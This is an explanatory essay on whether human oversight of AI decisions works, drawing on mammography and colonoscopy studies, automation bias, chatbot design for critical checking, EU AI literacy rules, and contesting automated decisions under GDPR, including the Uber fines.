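1. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of the images at each level.
2. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
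3. Radiologists first read each image without the AI's marks. They then saw the marks, which were available only for scores of 8 to 10.
4. They called back women in the riskiest 1% unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. They could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

The second step concentrated human attention on the images most likely to show cancer. In earlier studies of the same AI, 87% to 90% of the cancers detected at screening were in images with the top score. If 1,000 women have six detectable cancers, about five will be among the 100 images with the highest scores and one among the other 900, so a second radiologist has far more to find in the first group. Concentrating attention this way cut the number of readings from 83,231 to 46,345 in the trial's first 80,000 women.

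The third step made radiologists form their own view before they saw where the AI had found something. This was only a partial safeguard against automation bias, because they could see the risk score from the start. The AI's marks were also easy to check. A radiologist can look at the marked spot and judge whether it is a tumour, much as the user of Fok and Weld's maze can trace the path, but a loan officer has nothing comparable to look at.

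Of the 16 radiologists who took part, 14 had more than five years of experience in breast imaging, and 12 read at least 5,000 cases a year. Only those with more than two years of experience could read images alone.

The researchers tested all these features as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. The trial also compared radiologists who used AI with radiologists who didn't, and had no group in which the AI worked alone. It shows that AI helped radiologists, but not how many of the AI's mistakes they caught.

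Another Swedish trial comes closer to answering that. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, while the AI alone found 2% fewer. The radiologist seems to have improved detection, but the margins of error overlap, so the gain may be small. In South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each image, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review advises against averaging these trials because they were designed to answer different questions.

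Programmes outside trials have had similar success. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025), Denmark's screening programme found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI and 7.0 without, and its false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised trial because other things may also have changed.

There are still reasons for caution about the main trial. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, an expert notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine. The trial also did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. Even with AI, screening missed about one cancer in five.

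### Time, authority and knowledge

The Swedish radiologists had the time to look, the authority to decide and the knowledge to judge what they saw. Many overseers lack at least one of these. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve flawed assumptions about oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). They include the beliefs that overseers know what to do, can do it and have the authority to decide.

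Lack of time was part of the problem in Robodebt, the Australian government's 2016–2019 scheme to recover welfare overpayments. Software compared tax records with the income people had reported and generated debt notices when the two differed. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but their performance targets rewarded them for issuing more, and many passed them on without a proper check. The EDPS uses the case to show that overseers also need the right intentions, which an employer can easily undermine. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre likewise put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

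An overseer with plenty of time may still not pay attention. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time, and that Uber's system had not done enough to keep her attentive. Psychologists have long known that people are bad at watching for rare events. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that engineers automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it well. She called this "an impossible task". The driver was at fault, but it would be a mistake to hold only her responsible, since a company that gives people impossible tasks can then blame them for its own design.

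In other cases overseers had no real power. When an algorithm set British school grades in 2020, the exam regulator had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. In Poland, from 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Job centre advisers were allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear rules on when to intervene. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

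Even overseers with formal authority to overrule an AI system may not feel free to use it. An adviser who wrongly overrides the system has to answer for the decision, but can blame the software for a mistake made by following it. If the adviser's employer investigates only overrides, accepting every output is the safest choice for the adviser, even if this harms the job seeker.

Human overseers may not know enough to catch an AI system's mistakes. Judges and police officers in Spain's Basque Country used a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner, but reportedly often had too little training to interpret its scores. Many doctors who used IBM's Watson for Oncology did not understand it well enough to challenge its advice with confidence. Overseers who rely on a system for years may also lose the skills they need to check it. When AI agents act in large groups, events may move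 too fast for anyone to follow in real time.

The EDPS warns that an organisation may test a system less thoroughly if it expects an overseer to catch the remaining errors. Green makes a related argument against laws that rely on human oversight of government algorithms. The override condition gives both some support, because an overseer who misses most errors cannot make up for a system that makes more of them.

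Outsiders find it hard to tell whether oversight works. An external audit of VioGén, another Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers might have accepted the recommendations without thinking, or the recommendations might usually have been right. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove automation bias in a legal dispute.

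An organisation can get better evidence by testing its overseers. Airports already do this with security staff, using a system called Threat Image Projection. The software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether she caught them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends the test mainly because it keeps people alert and gives them feedback, but it also measures how many threats they miss.

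A bank could test how well a loan officer checks a model's decisions by mixing files with known mistakes, such as an income missing a digit, into her normal work, along with files it has already confirmed to be sound. The first set would show how many errors she catches, and the second how often she overturns a good decision. The test would cover only mistakes the bank knows how to plant, so it would not show whether she can recognise a good borrower whom the model underrates.

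## What helps users to keep judging AI output critically?

A loan officer who catches most planted errors in her first year may miss them in her fifth if she has left most of the judging to the credit model in between. Bainbridge also described this problem in 1983. Automation takes over the routine cases on which people practise their judgement and leaves them the exceptions, which require it most.

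Regular users of AI might catch fewer of its mistakes, either because they lose the skill to recognise a wrong answer or because they still have it but stop making the effort to check. Practice is needed to rebuild a lost skill, but users who have stopped checking may only need a reason to start again. Few studies can show which of the two has happened.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and it was active on some days only. In examinations without the tool, the doctors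 found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

These figures measure how well the doctors performed on real patients, but can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were making less effort. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the tool and were less motivated and focused without it. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking, which might have helped to distinguish lost skill from reduced effort.

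AI may have caused only part of the decline, or none of it. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the later patients may have differed in other ways. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Even with the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier, possibly because the later patients had fewer adenomas. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

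A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Doctors and what they found | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced: at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
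| Norway, experienced: at least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced: at least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The results make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely for the experienced Norwegian doctors. But the trial excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding those. The results for inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret, because these doctors had up to two years to improve anyway, and three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

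Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had probably become less attentive rather than less able, although the Norwegians could also have lost some skill and regained it with practice. When a hospital's AI tool fails for a morning, its doctors are in the same position as the Polish doctors, so the Norwegian result offers little reassurance in that case.

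Learning with AI may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with a detection tool later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without one. But they studied only six doctors, using existing records.

### What office workers report

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI for a task, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability. Many said their work had shifted from producing text or finding information to checking and adapting the AI's output. Those who didn't check mentioned time pressure, a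 belief that checking was not their job, or too little knowledge of the subject to improve the answer.

All of these findings are self-reported, and nobody tested whether the workers had become worse at spotting errors or whether the answers they accepted were wrong. Lee and colleagues asked about actions, such as comparing an answer with another source, because people find it difficult to observe their own thinking. But asking about actions can miss some of that thinking, because a worker may think hard about an answer and then leave it unchanged.

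The survey also can't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. Some people may have stopped checking a certain kind of answer because those answers had been right for months, which would be calibrated trust. Less effort is sensible when little is at stake, as with the wording of a party invitation. The finding is more worrying for people who lack the knowledge to check, because they can't tell whether their confidence is justified.

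### Practising with an assistant

Experiments on learning provide better evidence of cause and effect. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve fractions problems online. Half could ask GPT-5, which had the correct solutions in its instructions, for help with the first 12 problems. They then lost access without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. Those who had used the AI got 57% of these right and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout got 74% right and skipped 11%.

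In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. Their second experiment gives a better estimate because it tested everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was not.

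These experiments measure how well people do on their own after a session in which they left much of the practice to the AI, and perhaps how willing they still are to try. They don't measure the loss of an established skill, since people don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes.

How people use the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The two groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

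Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI helps or harms learning overall. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who learned it without AI. In Contractor and Reyes's, 211 people took a supervised test without AI, and those who had studied with an AI assistant scored higher by about a quarter of the typical spread between participants. They kept most of that gain a week later. The gains went mainly to people who had asked for explanations of concepts, while those who had asked the assistant to write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

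The strongest evidence that an assistant's design can make a difference comes from a school. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Bastani and colleagues gave some of roughly 1,000 pupils free use of GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those pupils did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in a later exam without it. Liu and colleagues report that a tutor version, which guided pupils instead of just answering, partly prevented the harm. An assistant that always answers at once may therefore make users worse at judging its answers, and having them do some of the work may avoid this.

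### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Designers can make users think before they accept the AI's answer, an approach called cognitive forcing. The simplest method is to have users commit to their own answer first. If the AI then disagrees, they have a reason to look for the mistake, which may be theirs or the AI's.

The classic test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Participants had to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People relied on wrong suggestions less often under these designs than when they saw suggestions with ordinary explanations.

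But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. A company that introduced such a design for everyone would therefore annoy many of its customers and help those least inclined to check the least. It also has a commercial reason to avoid these designs, since a customer who finds one chatbot tiresome can easily switch to another.

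People who decide before seeing the AI's answer may still abandon a correct judgment. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, most people who had judged an application correctly on their own changed their minds when the model gave a wrong answer with explanations. People can also stick to a wrong first impression and reject good advice. A patient who knows nothing about a drug can only guess, so her own answer is of little use for checking the AI's.

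A user may benefit more from a question than from a statement. Lee and colleagues cite research in which people became better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones when an AI phrased its explanations as questions. For example, it might ask "Does this study show that the drug caused the rash?" instead of stating that it did. The user still has to do some reasoning, but she doesn't have to know the answer beforehand.

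### When a chatbot admits doubt

A system can also show users how likely each of its answers is to be wrong. If these estimates are accurate, users can focus on checking the least reliable answers.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People may read the personal phrase as a warning about the answer in front of them and the impersonal one as a remark about medicine in general.

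Phrases that express doubt help users only if they are more common in a system's wrong answers than in its correct ones. If a chatbot words both equally hesitantly, users will reject both more often. If it words a wrong answer confidently, the absence of a warning may reassure users, much as the breast-screening readers missed more cancers when the AI had left them unmarked. Before adding such phrases, a developer needs to measure how often the system is wrong with and without them, because they give users no useful information if the two rates are similar.

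Even well-placed doubt only helps people decide which cases to check. A loan officer who sees a 60% confidence score on a model's prediction about an applicant knows to read the file carefully, but she may find nothing in it that helps her improve on the prediction.

### Sources that are quick to check

Users can check an answer against its source, but they have to open the source, find the relevant passage and understand it. Whether they do so depends largely on how much time and effort it takes. A link to a 40-page report may make an answer look well supported without making it any easier to check.

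In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with the help of a language model. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, but reliance on incorrect answers fell when sources were provided or when the explanations contradicted themselves. Both reductions are desirable, because people became more sceptical when they had reason to be.

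Providing sources helps less if the system also gives users a reason not to read them. Warren and colleagues found that people opened fewer documents when they were also given a written explanation. A chatbot that summarises its sources at length may have the same effect. In the study of verification by Yazan and colleagues, nearly a third of participants consulted no ordinary websites.

### A question about grapefruit juice

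Suppose a woman takes simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. She asks a chatbot whether she can drink grapefruit juice with her "cholesterol tablets". The correct answer is that she should avoid it, because grapefruit juice can raise the level of simvastatin in her blood, which increases the risk of muscle damage. Some related drugs, such as rosuvastatin, don't have this problem.

With a plain design, the chatbot replies in a friendly paragraph that a glass a day is fine and does not affect common cholesterol drugs such as rosuvastatin. The statement about rosuvastatin is true. Nothing in the paragraph looks wrong, and if she has no symptoms for a few weeks, she will probably conclude that the advice was good.

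A design that prompts checking could work like this:

1. The chatbot asks what her tablets are called. She looks at the box and types "simvastatin".
2. It asks whether she has heard anything about grapefruit and this drug. She vaguely remembers a warning.
3. It makes the same mistake as before and replies that the juice is fine, but adds: "I'm not sure this applies to simvastatin."
4. Under the answer it shows the sentence on grapefruit juice from the leaflet for simvastatin, with a link to the full leaflet.

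The leaflet tells her to avoid grapefruit juice, so she can see within seconds that the answer is wrong. She doesn't need to understand how the drug works or how the chatbot reached its answer. The second step gives her a reason to read the leaflet, and from the third she knows what to look for. If the chatbot had picked the leaflet for rosuvastatin, she could still catch the mistake, because she has just read the name on her own box.

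All this takes her perhaps a minute, which is little time to spend on a drug she takes every day. If the chatbot asked similar questions when she wanted to know the capital of Australia, she would soon learn to click past them. A developer could show the prompts only for questions about health, money or law, but would then have to ensure that users don't take a missing prompt as a sign that the answer is right.

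A simpler design puts the same warning under every answer: "AI can make mistakes. Ask your doctor." This may be worse than it looks, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people ask the question, and the chatbot's answer is right for 80 of them and wrong for 20.

| Design | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | People who respond correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 76 | 4 | 80 |
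| Same warning on every answer | 60 | 8 | 68 |
| Relevant sentence from the leaflet | 76 | 14 | 90 |

The warning doubles the number of wrong answers that people reject, but acceptance falls by 20 percentage points for right and wrong answers alike. People have become more suspicious without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A study that counted only rejected wrong answers would make the warning look like a success. Unlike the leaflet, the warning involves a trade-off. Here it prevents four people from following wrong advice and leads 16 to ignore good advice, so it does more good than harm if following wrong advice is more than four times as bad as ignoring good advice.

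### Feedback on past accuracy

Users could also judge an AI system by its record if they remembered it correctly, but *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that they do. In one experiment, people reviewed a system that drew boxes around objects in pictures, and thought it was getting worse although its accuracy stayed constant. In two others, people reviewed a system that sorted texts by topic, and thought it was getting better when it wasn't.

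Correcting a system's mistakes didn't help participants judge its accuracy either. Those who moved misplaced boxes to the right position trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers as right or wrong. Whether they believed the system was learning from their corrections made no difference. Adjusting the words the text system treated as important, which is partly a matter of opinion, did not reduce trust. Honeycutt and colleagues studied feedback from users, so they didn't test whether showing users the system's record would help. But their experiments show that people who spend their day fixing errors may come to distrust a system more than its record justifies.

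If an AI system displayed how often it had been wrong, users would not have to rely on memory. For example, a loan officer's screen could show that 31 of the last 200 self-employed applicants the model recommended failed to repay. The figure must cover cases like the one she is judging, and she could not learn from it whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid. A chatbot company would find such a record even harder to compile, because it rarely learns what happened to users such as the woman with the grapefruit juice.

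In an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, AI explanations misled people even though they received immediate feedback on every decision. Users who know that a system is wrong 20% of the time still can't tell from that figure which of its outputs are wrong.

### Practice with known errors

People can learn what a system's mistakes look like by seeing some in advance. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial plant and received automated advice about faults. Those who had been given wrong advice during training later checked the advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment was small and long predates chatbots, but the finding probably still applies. By contrast, the radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment started with ten correct suggestions in a row, just as a new user may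 start with a week of good answers.

The airport screeners' test with fictional weapons extends this kind of practice into daily work. It suits jobs in which an employer can plant an error, reveal it at once and prevent any harm. A hospital could do this with old scans whose diagnosis is certain. A chatbot company could hardly give a patient false advice about her medicine for practice, but it could offer her a short exercise with labelled examples before her first medical question.

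The number and type of planted errors also matter. If a bank's model is wrong in 5% of cases but 30% of the practice files contain errors, the loan officer may learn to distrust it too much. If every planted error is a missing digit, she will only practise finding missing digits. The practice set should include correct outputs that look odd and wrong ones that look ordinary, and trainers should tell her how common errors are in real files.

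### Training and Article 4

General training in what AI can and can't do is the easiest remedy for employers to introduce. It could help users to ask whether the system had the information it needed, whether a fluent answer might be invented, and when to consult a colleague. But there is little evidence that it improves their judgement of individual answers. A language model's errors still misled doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Teaching people that AI systems make mistakes is much easier than teaching them to recognise a mistake when they are busy.

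Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations that develop AI systems or use them professionally to address "AI literacy". The Act defines this as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Originally, organisations had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of literacy among their staff.

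The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened that duty. The amended Article 4, in force since 27 July 2026, requires organisations to take "measures to support the development of AI literacy" among employees and others who operate AI systems on their behalf, such as contractors. Organisations must take account of these people's knowledge, experience and training, the setting in which they will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it. The article states that organisations don't have to guarantee a specific level of literacy for any individual.

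Many summaries describe an earlier version. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the European Commission first proposed to drop the employers' duty and have governments and the Commission encourage literacy instead. Parliament insisted on keeping the duty in a weaker form, so employers no longer have to aim for a "sufficient level" of literacy. The Commission and national governments must now help employers to fulfil the duty, and the Commission must publish practical examples. The main justification given in the amending regulation is the burden on smaller companies. The regulation also states that strict obligations would not suit every organisation.

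Employers have a lot of freedom. According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, they need no standard course, outside certificate or AI officer. The regulator advises them to keep records, because a lack of literacy could breach their duty of care, especially if someone comes to harm. The AI Act's list of fines did not cover Article 4 when Cabral (2025) examined it, and the National Law Review reports that the Commission left penalties to national law.

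A bank could probably comply by giving its loan officers a suitable course and recording who attended. Attendance does not show whether they judge the credit model any better afterwards, and employers have few good ways to find out. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, notes that the validated tests of AI literacy were built for students and the general public. It therefore advises against certificates for now, since they could become a box-ticking exercise. For people who oversee high-risk systems such as credit scoring, it recommends a documented assessment of competence at least once a year.

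The bank could base that assessment on files with planted errors, and test each loan officer before the course, soon afterwards, and a few months later, once she is back to using the model every day. The course has helped her if she rejects more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the right ones.

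## Can people contest a decision made about them?

However well a bank trains its loan officers, they will let some wrong refusals through. The applicant is then often the only person who has both a reason to object and facts that the bank lacks. Contestability is the practical possibility for him, as the decision subject, to dispute the decision as wrong and have it reversed. A successful challenge takes four steps, in this order:

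1. He has to know that software made or shaped the decision. If he thinks an experienced lender weighed up his business and found it weak, he may not object at all.
2. He has to learn the grounds, meaning the data the bank used about him and what counted against him.
3. He has to reach someone who can reverse the decision. A call-centre employee who can only read the refusal back to him is no help.
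4. He has to obtain a remedy. If the bank admits its mistake after he has lost his van and his customers, lending him €12,000 may no longer be enough.

People drop out at every step. If 70% of wrongly refused applicants get through each of the four steps, only about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) get through them all. The bank never hears from most of the others, so a small number of complaints is poor evidence that its decisions are sound.

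### Disputing a decision or changing the result

Contestability differs from recourse, which means telling the plumber what to change to get a different result. As Freiesleben and colleagues explain, recourse assumes the refusal was correct. On that assumption, the plumber probably wouldn't have repaid, so he should pay off €4,000 of debt and apply again. Contestability assumes the refusal may have been a mistake, in which case the bank should lend to him now.

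An applicant who follows recourse advice may have to make up for the bank's mistake. If the plumber has a receipt for the payment that the bank recorded as missed, the bank should give back the six points it deducted. Under the recourse advice, he would have to pay off €3,000 of debt to earn the same six points. Freiesleben and colleagues suspect that researchers have neglected contestability partly because companies have little incentive to give people evidence against their own decisions.

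One way to judge a bank's refusal of a loan is by the bank's own aims. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know who will, so it accepts applicants whose estimated risk is below a chosen limit. A refusal can be wrong because the applicant would have repaid. For example, someone who looks unable to repay on every measure might later win the lottery. Refusing him was a mistake in hindsight, but nobody could have shown that at the time. A refusal can also be wrong because the applicant's true circumstances put him within the limit, but bad data or a bad model hid this.

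Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a bank to reverse a decision by its own standards.

| Evidence | The plumber's case | What he needs from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data about him | A receipt for the payment he supposedly missed | The data it used, and a way to try corrected values in the model |
| Equally good models that disagree | 30 of 100 such models would approve him | The results of the alternative models |
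| Relevant facts the model ignored | A signed two-year contract to maintain a landlord's boilers | A chance to submit the contract, and someone to consider it |

A person has the strongest case against a bank's decision when the data behind it are wrong, because a bank that trusts its model has to accept the score it produces from the corrected figures. If the person could try out values in the model, they would see at once whether a receipt that corrects the figures is enough to change the decision.

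Disagreement among models is weaker evidence, because the 70 models that would reject his application are as accurate as the 30 that would approve it. It is a better reason to review his file again than to grant him the loan.

The boiler contract raises a different difficulty, because a model trained without data on such contracts can't estimate how one affects a borrower's risk. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that ideal predictions based on more information lead, on average, to no more wrong decisions than those based on less, but banks don't have ideal models. The plumber therefore has to explain to the bank why the contract makes him a safer borrower, and the two negotiate. This probably favors people who write good letters.

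All three kinds of evidence also depend on the applicant accepting the bank's aims. If the plumber thinks the bank tolerates too little risk from small businesses, his complaint is about its policy, and no correction to his file will settle it. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply the evidence, and who should mediate, when the two sides want different things.

They argue that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may already entitle people to all this evidence. For example, it gives them a right to express their point of view, which could include submitting a boiler contract. This is a generous reading, since the law gives little detail on how a person should contest a decision.

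### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The right to contest is in Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision.

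Article 22 is worded as a right, but the EU's data protection authorities interpreted it as a prohibition in guidelines first adopted in 2017. This interpretation matters most to people who never complain, because a company has to obey a prohibition from the start but could ignore a right until somebody invoked it.

The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may leave a significant decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

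Many disputes are about the meaning of "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. The law firm Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) explains that the article covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A company can't avoid it by having an employee approve every score, because the authorities' guidelines don't count a "token review" as meaningful involvement.

Article 22's right to contest covers only decisions that nobody properly reviewed. If a loan officer properly examines the plumber's file and wrongly confirms the refusal, the plumber can't use that right, though other articles still let him see his data and have errors in it corrected. Overseers often accept a system's errors, so the right may exclude many wrong decisions.

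### Credit scores and trade secrets

Many lenders buy their scores from a credit bureau, which makes it harder to say who decided. The bureau can argue that it only calculated a number, and the bank can point to the employee who signed the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on this on 7 December 2023 in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it. Bureaus, as well as lenders, therefore have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

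People can disagree about whether a bank "draws strongly" on a score. A bank that nearly always follows the score may have checked each file and agreed, but outsiders will find it as hard to tell whether it did as they found it with the police officers who used VioGén. The Court's reasoning seems to apply to a score from a bank's own model too, but the case concerned a score from a separate company.

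The second ruling, on 27 February 2025, helps people learn the grounds for such decisions. The GDPR requires companies that make them to disclose "meaningful information about the logic involved". In case C-203/22, which concerned the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet, the Court decided that this means the procedure and principles the company actually applied. A general list of what lenders consider would not be enough for the plumber, who would need to learn how his own debts and payment record had counted.

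Companies often refuse such requests because they regard their models as trade secrets. After C-203/22, a company that makes this claim has to put it to the competent authority or court instead of simply declining to answer. The bank no longer decides alone what to withhold, though the plumber may still not see everything. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

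*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), from the trade publication PPC Land, lists later cases. In November 2025 a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it calculated individual scores. In August 2026 a court in Berlin upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

Neither ruling guarantees a useful explanation, because a bank can still choose which of several accurate explanations to give. A right to meaningful information gives a person contesting a decision an answer to start from, but they may need to ask further questions to find the mistake.

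### When does a human review count?

Because the word "solely" matters so much, companies need to know what makes a review meaningful. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published draft guidance on this question for consultation. According to PPC Land's summary of the draft, a reviewer must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use that authority when the case warrants it.

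An employer can give reviewers authority in a job description, but it needs evidence to show that they use it. For example, a bank could report how well its loan officers handled files with planted errors.

Dutch judges have applied a similar standard. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a lawsuit by four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged suspected fraud. In three of the four cases, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

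The court expected Uber to prove that its reviews were meaningful. A driver can't observe what a reviewer in another country reads, or for how long, so he would almost always lose if he had to prove that the reviewer had barely looked at his file.

### The Uber drivers' complaint

A much larger case about Uber shows how long all four steps can take. From 2018 to 2022, Uber used software to monitor drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. If the software detected signs of possible fraud, such as an unnecessary detour to raise the fare, it suspended the driver's account, and the driver could not earn money through Uber. According to the Dutch regulator, it also suspended drivers with low ratings and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low.

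| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complains to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers |
| April 2021 | The Dutch regulator starts to investigate |
| December 2023 | It fines Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly |
| July 2024 | It fines Uber €290 million for transferring drivers' data outside the EU |
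| August 2026 | It fines Uber €824.99 million for automated decisions about drivers and for not telling them enough about these |

The French regulator, CNIL, passed the complaint to its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The two authorities then worked together on the evidence and the draft decision (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026).

The Dutch regulator found that no human had intervened in these deactivations, so it did not have to judge whether a review was good enough. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own" with such major consequences. The fine was the second largest under the GDPR, after one of €1.2 billion against Meta. It came to about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, out of a maximum of 4%.

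Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because the company deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber also says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations, which contradicts the regulator's finding.

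The figure of 126 covers only one of the years in question and excludes everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. Even a brief suspension can leave a driver unable to pay rent. Still, a court may reasonably ask whether the fine, which the regulator calculated from turnover, is proportionate to the number of drivers affected. Uber's own records should settle the factual disagreement about permanent deactivations. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) instead reports Uber as saying that it *no longer* deactivates accounts permanently by software alone.

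The fine may be reduced or overturned. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled by courts or were being challenged by companies. Uber is also contesting the fines from 2023 and 2024.

According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations. The company says its policies now include human review and a way to dispute suspensions. These changes help current Uber drivers, including many who never complained.

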